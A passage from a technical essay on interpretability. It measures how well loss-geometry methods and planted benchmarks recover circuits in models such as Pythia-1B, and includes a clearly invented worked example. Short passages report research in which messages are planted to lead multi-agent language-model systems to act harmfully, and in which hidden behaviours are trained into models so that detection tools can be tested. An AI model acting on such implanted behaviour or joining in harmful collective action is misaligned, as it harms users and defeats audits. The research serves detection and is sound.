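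The best evidence concerns the stack. The researchers identified 24 directions in the model's activations that represent the stack's contents, and removed them from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The early components therefore carry stack information that the model uses.

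This is strong evidence that the circuit exists, but it doesn't establish the circuit's boundaries the way a planted record would. For strings with only two types of bracket, restoring 13 components was enough to recover 80% of the contrast at the final checkpoint. An appendix also lists 11 heads that look up the required type, seven of which aren't among the 26. Depending on what counts as part of the circuit, it has 13, 26 or 33 components, and the denominator of recall changes accordingly.

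Interventions can also mislead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that an experimenter can remove the wrong quantity by accident, and that accuracy can't reflect further damage once it has reached its floor. It recommends controls on held-out data, which the stack experiment has. Missing components are harder to rule out. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined the published GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name, and found that adding back selected components made the circuit reproduce many more of the model's exact wrong answers. A circuit that explains a model's successes can therefore omit components that contribute to its errors. Pythia-1B gets about two in five closing brackets wrong, so its documented circuit may also be incomplete.

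### Why the usual samples left the trained model

Ji and colleagues first ran plain SGLD on every component at all 154 released checkpoints. With step size η, the noise SGLD adds to each weight has a typical size of √(ηs) after s steps. For a head, with η = 0.000025 and s = 160, this is 0.063, about 2.6 times the size of a typical weight. At each step, the loss gradient moved the weights only about a hundred-thousandth as far as the noise did.

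When they disturbed the whole model this way, its average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats that would result from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. The samples therefore described a network that could barely predict anything, rather than the neighbourhood of the trained one.

More standard settings, with a localization strength γ of 100, caused a different failure. The weights still moved by about three times their usual size, but the loss now pulled strongly enough to train the model on the small batch of bracket strings. The average loss fell below its starting value, and the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 tests at the smaller step size. Lau and colleagues described this problem and suggested smaller steps, shorter chains or stronger localization, although the first two may explore too little. In Pythia-1B,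 limiting the weights' movement to 5% of their usual size required a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the samples reflected only the localization. Adaptive samplers, which Hitchcock and Hoogland found less sensitive to step size, shouldn't remove this limit, because γ alone determines how far the samples eventually spread in directions that the loss doesn't constrain.

Ji and colleagues therefore stopped relying on the sampler to stay close. For their measurements across training, they used this procedure:

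1. Choose one component and move its weights in a random direction, by a set fraction r of their typical size. Then make the opposite move.
2. Compare the altered model's predictions with the original's by their *KL divergence*, which is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.
3. Keep the sample only if the divergence is at most 0.02 nats and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, both on closing brackets and on all tokens. (A few similar limits also apply.)
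4. Give samples with a lower divergence more weight, as the localized posterior would.

As with compiled models, comparing the model with its own predictions makes the starting weights an exact minimum. With r at 2.5%, practically every sample passed. With r at 20%, all the samples passed for only 52% of the tested combinations of component and checkpoint.

### Four measurements of the loss

For small moves, the average divergence caused by disturbing a component is

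average divergence ≈ A · r² + B · r⁴

A is the *Fisher trace*, half the sum of the curvatures in all directions of the component's weights. It measures how quickly predictions change when the weights move a little. B is the *quartic coefficient*, which measures how far the loss departs from a parabola. For the layer 2 MLP at the end of training, A is 0.506 and B is 1.215. The quartic term adds 2.4% to the quadratic one when r is 10%, and 9.6% when r is 20%.

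The third measurement is a *count of constrained directions*. If τr² is very large, even slightly curved directions contribute their full 1/2 to the LLC estimate, so the estimate is roughly half the number of constrained directions. Suppose a component has two directions with curvature 1 and thousands of flat ones, and training raises the two curvatures to 10. The sum of the curvatures goes from 2 to 20, but the number of constrained directions is still two.

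In Pythia-1B, each tenfold increase in τr² multiplied the count by about four, because there were always more directions with slightly lower curvatures. The count therefore has no natural stopping point and is meaningful only together with the τr² used to obtain it.

The *pairwise terms* describe the effect of changing two components together. If the resulting divergence differs from the sum of the divergences from changing each component alone, then changing one affects how the network responds to changes in the other.

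### Ranking the components

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of each of the 144 components and compared the ranking with the damage done by zeroing each one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64. It was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs, so the agreement isn't just due to a difference between the two types. Their τr² of 10 was low enough that the LLC estimate ranks the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does (a correlation of 0.997), so they were in effect comparing total curvature with the damage.

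On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The researchers also had not identified the circuit on natural text, although stack information matters there too, since removing it lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

The result also depends on how the experimenter scales the disturbances. The main test moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights around it. When the researchers instead moved all weights of the same model by the same absolute amount, the correlation rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The scale therefore also needs to be fixed before deriving recall from such a ranking.

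### Following a component through training

A ranking at one checkpoint can't date a mechanism. For that, Ji and colleagues looked at changes between neighbouring checkpoints and asked whether a component's geometry changes when its ablation effect does. They controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. As a check, they also compared each component's geometry with the median ablation effect of all components instead of its own. The table gives the median correlations for three measurements:

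| Measurement | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace follows causal changes, with a positive correlation for 97% of the components. But a component's trace follows the median component's causal changes almost as well as its own, so it can help date a change in the model but not locate it. One reason is that a component's Fisher trace depends on the rest of the network. When the researchers mixed weights from different checkpoints, they could attribute only 21% of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights. The rest came from changes in its inputs and in the layers that use its output.

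The count is more specific to each component, but it performs poorly inside the circuit, where it matters most here. Its correlation with a component's own ablation effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The researchers attribute this to the circuit's components growing more important along directions that the loss already constrains, as in the example of two curvatures rising from 1 to 10. A method that detects only new constrained directions would miss much of this growth.

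The *gain Fisher* measures how sharply predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. This is close to a small ablation, so it isn't a very independent test, and its near-perfect 0.97 mainly shows that weak and complete ablations agree.

The quartic coefficient doesn't identify important components either. Its changes had a correlation of −0.07 with changes in the ablation effect. Across checkpoints, it had a correlation of 0.50 with the original SGLD estimates after controlling for the same variables and the Fisher trace. When SGLD moves too far, its estimates therefore partly reflect how quickly the loss rises at a distance, a trend that most components share.

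### Eight heads that cover for one another

Testing heads one at a time can miss an important part of a circuit, as the eight heads of layer 0 show. At step 32,000, the model's contrast was 3.55. Zeroing any one of these heads hardly changed it, and the eight separate effects added up to only 0.08, or 0.46 ignoring their signs. Zeroing all eight together lowered the contrast by 2.80.

Ji and colleagues summed the Fisher traces of the eight heads and compared changes in this sum with both kinds of ablation. The correlation was 0.71 for the summed single ablations and 0.03 for the joint one, but damage was measured by KL divergence for the first figure and by contrast for the second. With contrast for both, the correlations are much closer, at 0.22 and 0.03. Still, the summed trace did not track changes in the group's importance. At step 32,000, it was 0.19, less than half its final value of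 0.41, although zeroing the group did almost twice as much damage then as at the end of training. By the end, most of the redundancy had disappeared, with a joint effect of 1.56 and single effects totaling 1.33.

A small example from the same study shows why disturbing one component at a time can fail completely. Take a network with two weights and the output

a + b − ab

where training has set both a and b to 1, so the output is 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is u²v². While b stays at its trained value, v is zero, so the error is zero however far a moves. Ablation, curvature and the LLC of a alone all give zero, exactly as they would for a weight that does nothing.

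*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for common ways of scoring components. A backup that is completely inactive in the intact model can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Real models have backups that come close to this. When *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) removed all the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The paper identified eight such backups.

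To find these backups, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, then ranked every other head by how much its ablation effect had grown. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model (neither figure is recall). When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the approach works only if the analyst already knows the right heads to remove.

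An experimenter could apply the same idea to loss geometry by measuring the geometry of all components, removing the ones already found, and measuring the rest again to see which have become more constrained. In the example with two weights, setting b to zero turns the squared error into u², and a then has an LLC of 1/2. She would have to remove several layer-0 heads at once, because the remaining heads compensate when one is removed.

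Measuring a group of components together isn't enough to detect redundancy. The joint LLC estimate of the eight heads was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates, because directions that constrain the same predictions overlap, while the joint ablation effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Pairwise terms come closer to detecting redundancy. Ji and colleagues measured them for 43 pairs in the circuit, 28 of them among the layer-0 heads. On three fresh sets of strings, the median correlation between these terms and the extra effect of removing both components was between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for matched pairs outside the circuit. The correlation is real but weak, and testing every pair in the model would take 10,296 measurements at each checkpoint.

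### From a ranking to recall

None of these correlations is a recall figure. To get one, an experimenter can rank all 144 components by a geometric measurement, take the top 26, and count how many belong to the circuit:

recall = (circuit components among the top 26) / 26

A random ranking would put, on average, about 4.7 circuit components (26 × 26/144) in the top 26, for a recall of 18%. It would rarely put more than eight there.

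*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes a calculation of this kind. It compares each method's top 15 components with 15 known heads of the name-completion circuit. Three related gradient-based methods each found nine or ten of the heads, a recall of 60% to 67%. Another method found none, although its components reproduced the model's behaviour well. Of its 15 components, 12 were MLPs, and the reference list contains only heads.

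The published data don't allow an exact recall figure for Pythia-1B, because Ji and colleagues list the geometry of only 33 components, the 26 in the circuit and seven others chosen at random. They report that the original SGLD estimates placed all eight layer-0 heads among the top 23 at the final checkpoint, so recall for that ranking is at least 8/26, or 31%. But those estimates came from samples that had moved away from the trained model's weights, and their rankings were almost the same on natural text as on artificial strings, while ablation rankings differed widely between the two. The heads may rank highly because disturbing the first layer damages any prediction, whether or not it involves brackets.

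The partial list also shows a problem with the chance level of 4.7. An MLP in this model has 16 times as many weights as a head, and at the end of training every listed MLP has a higher Fisher trace than every listed head. If the same is true of the unlisted components, all 16 MLPs rank above all the heads. Ten of these MLPs belong to the circuit, so recall is at least 10/26, or 38%. It is at most 20/26, or 77%, because only ten of the top 26 places remain for the circuit's 16 heads.

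Filling those ten places with heads at random would add 1.25 circuit components on average, for a recall of 43%. A geometric method has to beat that figure, because listing the MLPs first and then choosing heads at random is enough to reach it. The Fisher trace may not do much better. One of the five randomly chosen heads outside the circuit has a higher trace than 13 of the 16 heads inside it, although five heads are too few for a reliable estimate.

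Counting stages instead of components makes the problem worse. If finding one component counts as finding a stage, then finding only the MLPs would cover four of the five stages, for a recall of 80%. The missed stage, which looks up the required type, consists entirely of heads.

Ranking heads and MLPs separately would be fairer. By chance, the top 16 heads would include two from the circuit, and the top ten MLPs would include 6.25. The heads are the better test because the MLPs leave so little room to improve on chance.

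## Computing a recall figure and applying it to other models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to report what share of a large set of planted mechanisms a method based on loss curves or susceptibilities finds. Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for a single carrying skill, and the match rate of Gordon and colleagues isn't recall. Snikkers and colleagues examined thousands of automata, but looked for the same property in each. The only other property they tested for was a symmetry, in which a machine treats the letters A and B exactly as it treats the digits 0 and 1. The susceptibilities of symmetric machines had a median deviation from symmetry of 0.015, compared with 0.183 for the others.

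*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), from a neighbouring field, comes closer to this kind of measurement. It plants groups of messages that together lead a system of language models to do something harmful, then tests whether a method can identify the cause. It used 990 cases for development and set aside another 680 when tuning a key threshold. On the development cases, recall for the type of mechanism was 0.83 when two messages acted jointly and 0.84 when three did. Much of the design carries over, although these mechanisms are in messages rather than a network's weights.

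### A worked example with 40 planted rules

The following study is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and its results are invented.

A builder trains small transformers on a billion tokens of artificial text made of random filler words with rules mixed in. Each rule has its own cue word, which is always followed by one of 16 answer words. The right answer depends on a key word earlier in the passage, and each rule has its own table matching keys to answers. A network that doesn't use the key can only guess among the 16 answers, which gives a loss of ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

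The 40 rules differ in three ways:

- **Frequency.** A rule's answers make up 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% or 0.0001% of the text. Even the rarest rule occurs about 1,000 times.
- **Size of effect.** In a strong rule, the key always determines the answer, so learning the rule lowers the loss by 2.77 nats. In a weak rule, the indicated answer follows only 25% of the time and each of the other 15 follows 5% of the time, so the loss falls by only 0.18 nats.
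- **Redundancy.** Either one attention head carries the rule, or two heads do and each can manage alone. The builder enforces this with interchange interventions during training, as Gupta and colleagues do.

This gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations, with two rules for each. One rule of each pair goes into the development models and the other into the test models, so both sets cover all 20 combinations but share no rules.

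Before anyone applies the method, the builder checks by ablation which rules the finished networks use. A planted record can be wrong even when the planting seems to have worked. In the study of collective misalignment, the planted labels agreed with labels based on the system's behaviour in only 85% of cases. If a method finds 14 of 20 rules, but the network never learned three of the other six, the method's recall is 14/17, or 82%, not 70%. The builder has to remove such rules from the record before seeing the method's results, because otherwise the builder would be tempted to look for reasons to exclude only the rules the method missed.

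### Fixing the choices in advance

The experimenter also fixes the matching rule before tuning anything. Here the rule is the earlier one, which requires at least 80% purity and more than 50% coverage. The order matters because the best settings can depend on what counts as a match. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison in which SAE features had the most accurate directions at one level of sparsity but were active on the right inputs most reliably at another.

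The analyst then tunes the method on the development models, using recall as the score. She limits the number of clusters so that she can't raise recall by reporting thousands. Tuning on a substitute score could lead her to choose worse settings. Researchers often judge circuits by *faithfulness*, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when they replace the signals outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that discovery methods had returned for four language-model tasks. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. In one InterpBench model, faithfulness scores computed by replacing the outside signals with zeros gave the wrong ranking in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and altered versions of it.

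Once tuning is over, the analyst freezes every setting, because otherwise she could try all the options on the test models and pick whichever one found the most rules. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices involved in finding a circuit, such as the type of ablation and the size threshold, and takes every option from a published implementation. Circuits of a fixed size varied a lot across these options, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for random circuits. This was one task in one model, so the figures may not be typical.

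The analyst receives the test models, their checkpoints and a sample of tokens. She isn't told the rules or how many there are, because if she knew there were 20, she would know when to stop looking. In the study of collective misalignment, some of the comparison methods were given the true size of the planted group, which an auditor would not have. Once she has finished, a program that the builder wrote in advance compares her clusters with the record.

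With the sample size and minimum cluster size that Gordon and colleagues used, a method can't find the eight rules at the two lowest frequencies, so recall can't exceed 12/20, or 60%. The builder should therefore also supply a balanced sample, with 500 answers for every rule. If a method finds a rule only in the balanced sample, the method's signal was adequate and the ordinary sample was too small.

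### Models with nothing planted

Control models, which have no planted rules, show how many rules the method would seem to find by accident. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses control datasets in the same way to test methods that look for interactions between persona traits in language models' answers. It follows the *plasmode* approach, which plants a known effect in real data while keeping the data's structure. Any interaction that a method reports in a dataset with nothing planted is a false positive.

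For the transformers, the builder can make a control by shuffling each rule's answers among the passages where its cue occurs. This keeps the word frequencies the same, but the key no longer predicts the answer. The network still learns that one of 16 answers follows each cue, so those answers may form a cluster even though there is no rule to find.

Suppose the method matches 14 of the 20 rules in the test models and 4 of the 20 in the controls. Some of the 14 may then be accidental too. If an accidental match is as likely in the test models as in the controls, and d is the share of rules the method genuinely detects, then

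d + (1 − d) × 0.20 = 0.70

which gives d = 0.625. The experimenter should report both counts along with the corrected figure, because the correction assumes that accidental matches are equally likely for every rule.

### The uncertainty in 14 out of 20

Leaving the controls aside, 14 out of 20 is a recall of 0.70. With another 20 rules of the same kinds, the method would probably have found a few more or a few less. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty and works well for small samples. For a share p of n cases, its two ends are

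( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.70 and n = 20, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85. The method might therefore miss one rule in seven or more than half of them. To get within about ten percentage points either way, the experimenter would need about 80 rules.

A method that finds all of a random 20 rules could still have a miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. If it misses 14% of rules on average, the probability that it finds all 20 is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. To establish a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence, an auditor would have to see 59 rules without a miss. For a rate below 1%, she would need 299.

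It is tempting to reach such numbers by training the same 20 rules from five random seeds and counting 100 cases. Finding 70 of 100 would give a much narrower interval, from 0.60 to 0.78. But if the method always succeeds on the same 14 rules and always fails on the other six, the extra seeds add no information about other rules. When each of k rules has m seeds, the effective number of cases is roughly

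k · m / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same rule. With 20 rules and five seeds, this is 100 if ρ is 0, 33 if ρ is 0.5, and 20 if ρ is 1. An experimenter can handle this by resampling whole rules, with all their seeds, when she computes the interval.

The automata are an extreme case of the same problem. Snikkers and colleagues started with 18,980,499 machines that gave the right answers, but many differed only in instructions that the test strings never triggered. Setting those instructions to a standard value left 38,019 machines, still far more than the number of distinct algorithms one would expect for such a simple task.

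Different seeds are still worth running because all 20 rules in a network share one set of sampling chains, so a chain that samples poorly could miss many of them at once. If the number of rules found varies from 8 to 18 between seeds, the rules within a network aren't independent either, and the experimenter should resample whole networks as well.

To compare two methods, a researcher should test both on the same rules and count the rules that only one of them finds. Suppose that, out of 20 rules, method A finds 14 and method B finds 10. Six are found only by A and two only by B. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen by chance 29% of the time, so 20 rules are too few to tell these methods apart.

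### Recall by frequency and effect

Even a precise overall figure depends on which rules the builder chose. Suppose a method has a recall of 0.9 for common mechanisms and 0.2 for rare ones:

| Common mechanisms | Rare mechanisms | Expected number found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 27 + 2 = 29 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 30 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 0.375 |

Both rows use the same method. A builder can get a good result just by planting more of the common mechanisms, and she could do this unintentionally because they are easier to plant and confirm.

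In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known features, an SAE design called TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%. The best design's recall on one mix of features can also be a poor guide to the recall of other designs. With equal frequencies, another design recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

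An experimenter should therefore report recall as a curve against frequency and effect size. The invented 14 out of 20 might break down like this:

| Share of tokens | Strong rules found | Weak rules found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 75% |
| 0.001% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 25% |

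This breakdown is far more useful than the overall recall of 0.70. The method finds 90% of strong rules and 50% of weak ones, and as rules become rarer, it misses the weak ones first. That pattern would make sense if detection depended on a rule's contribution to the average loss, which is its frequency times its effect. A strong rule at 0.001% contributes about 0.000028 nats and a weak one at 0.01% contributes about 0.000018, so the two would be almost equally hard to find.

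But each row has only four rules, and finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. A logistic regression makes better use of the data by fitting all the rules at once:

log( recall / (1 − recall) ) = a + b · log(frequency) + c · strong + d · redundant

"Strong" and "redundant" are 1 for rules with that property and 0 for the rest. The coefficient d measures how much harder or easier a rule is to find when a second head can replace the first. The coefficients would be very imprecise with only 20 rules, so a study might plant 200, ten for each combination.

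### The dispute over planted test models

A curve from artificial text doesn't automatically apply to a model trained on ordinary data. Zach Furman, a co-author of the papers that introduced the LLC estimator and the loss kernel, has argued with one of InterpBench's creators about how much such tests can show.

Furman argued that most machine learning research has public benchmarks, which quickly expose bad ideas even when researchers use weak statistics. Interpretability has no score for whether someone has understood a network. He said that saliency maps, single-neuron studies and sparse autoencoders became popular, then stalled when researchers later found that much of the apparent insight was noise or held only in chosen cases. He concluded that interpretability researchers have to build their own safeguards, perhaps by borrowing standards from physics or neuroscience, and ask how they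 might be fooling themselves about each result.

His main example was *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors. It treated three video games as the chip's behaviours. When the researchers removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that particular games happen to need, so the result does not show that the chip has a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong. An analysis of the wiring similarly sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

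InterpBench's co-creator replied that the same study recommends, as a remedy, testing methods on complex systems whose workings are known, and asked why interpretability shouldn't require this. All the reasons for doubt would then reduce to one problem, making the test model realistic enough. That was the idea behind InterpBench, and the co-creator still thought researchers could make progress by improving such models and testing methods on them.

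Furman agreed that this was a valuable direction but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, both the training and the algorithm may be unrealistic. He didn't consider the problem insoluble, but he thought it meant that a higher score on InterpBench couldn't be treated as progress the way a higher score on a capabilities benchmark can.

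Both want more tests with known ground truth but disagree about how far to trust the results. The chip example supports both positions. Jonas and Kording could recognise the misleading results only because engineers already knew how the processor works, which is a reason to use planted models. But a poorly designed benchmark would have scored those same results highly. Removing transistors one by one explains almost nothing about the processor, yet it would have a recall of 100% if a method got credit for every transistor whose removal stops a game.

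### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

Bad results on a planted model would be easier to interpret if planted mechanisms were always easier to find than natural ones. Jonas and Kording argue this way about the chip, which is smaller than a brain, has no randomness and is completely open to experiment. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark built by training decision rules into language models, similarly argues that interpretability methods that struggle in such a simplified setting are unlikely to work in a real audit. A good result is less informative, since it may depend on the simplification.

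There is evidence that planting can make detection easier, though not reliably. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained unusual behaviours into language models in several ways and tested tools that read or alter the models' activations. Researchers normally add such a behaviour by finetuning a finished model, which can leave traces in its activations even on unrelated text. The tools often had more difficulty finding the behaviour when the researchers used a more realistic method, mixing examples of the behaviour into the model's original post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the results also varied with the behaviour, the architecture and how the researchers generated the training data, even among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly.

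Recall on planted mechanisms is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit on recall for natural ones. The tools in this study didn't measure loss geometry, so the size of the effect for developmental methods is unknown. An experimenter can estimate it by planting the same rules in several ways and adding the planting method to the regression.

### Planting rules in a natural model

The builder could make Furman's dilemma less severe by planting only the test cases in an otherwise natural model. She could retrain a small language model such as Pythia-14M on its usual text, with the 20 test rules mixed in from the start. She would know only those 20 mechanisms, but they would have to compete for weights with everything else the model learns, and the method would have to find them among the model's other mechanisms.

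If recall is 70% on artificial text and 45% in the language model, the difference shows how much the language model's other mechanisms interfere with finding the planted ones. The builder should also train the model without the planted rules and compare the clusters of ordinary tokens in the two versions. If the rules change many of these clusters, the model with the rules is no longer a good substitute for the natural one.

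To estimate recall for the model's own mechanisms, the researcher has to assume that the method finds them as often as it finds planted ones of similar frequency and effect. She can check this assumption on a few natural mechanisms that people have already worked out, such as induction. If the curve predicts a recall of 90% for mechanisms of that kind and the method misses most of the known ones, recall on planted rules is a poor guide to recall on natural mechanisms.

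If the assumption holds, she can reweight the curve to a different mix. Suppose that 5% of a model's mechanisms fall in the most common of the five frequency groups, followed by 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% in the rarest. Using the invented recalls from the table, the overall figure would be

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.51

instead of 0.70. Nobody knows the true mix for a real language model, so she should give the result for several plausible ones. The Wilson interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only the chance involved in drawing more rules from the same mix.

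### Estimating unseen mechanisms from overlap

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Two interpretability methods can take the place of the two catches.

Suppose method A finds 60 mechanisms in a model, method B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Method A found 30 of B's 50, so its recall seems to be about 60%. If its 60 findings are 60% of the total, there are about 100 mechanisms:

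estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the methods found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different mechanisms, which leaves about 20 of the estimated 100 unseen. Counting only error due to chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 84 to 115.

The calculation assumes that every finding is real and that the experimenter can tell when two findings are the same mechanism. If ten of A's findings are spurious and B missed all ten, the estimate should be 50 × 50 / 30, or 83. More importantly, the calculation assumes that A's chance of finding a mechanism doesn't depend on whether B found it, which is false if the methods tend to miss the same mechanisms. If the model has another 100 mechanisms that neither method can detect, the three counts and the estimate of 100 stay the same, but the true total is 200. A's recall is then 30% rather than the estimated 60%.

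The blind spots don't have to be complete. Take a model with 100 common and 100 rare mechanisms, and two methods that each have a recall of 0.9 for the common ones and 0.2 for the rare ones. Within each group, the methods succeed and fail independently:

| | Common | Rare | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by A | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Found by B | 90 | 20 | 110 |
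| Found by both | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 142 |

When all the mechanisms are pooled, the estimated total is 110 × 110 / 85, or 142. The two methods found 135 different mechanisms between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only seven, when they actually missed 65. The formula overestimates recall because both methods find the easy mechanisms, which makes the overlap large.

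Estimating each group separately gives the right answer here, so an experimenter should at least sort the findings by frequency and effect size. But the estimate for rare mechanisms then depends on just four mechanisms that both methods found. If both had found only two by chance, the estimate would have been 200. Sorting also doesn't help with mechanisms that neither method ever detects.

Loss curves and susceptibilities would make a poor pair, since both detect a mechanism only through its effect on the loss of the sampled tokens. SAEs use activations instead, but like Gordon and colleagues' clusters, they tend to miss rare patterns. The published comparison of those clusters with SAE features also doesn't provide the necessary counts, because several clusters can match the same feature.

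Planted models can show how far off the overlap estimate is for a particular pair of methods. Suppose that, in a test model with 20 rules, A finds 14, B finds 12 and 11 are on both lists. The estimated total is 14 × 12 / 11, or about 15. The two lists already contain 15 different rules, so the estimate suggests that almost nothing is missing, but the record of planted rules shows that both methods missed the same five.
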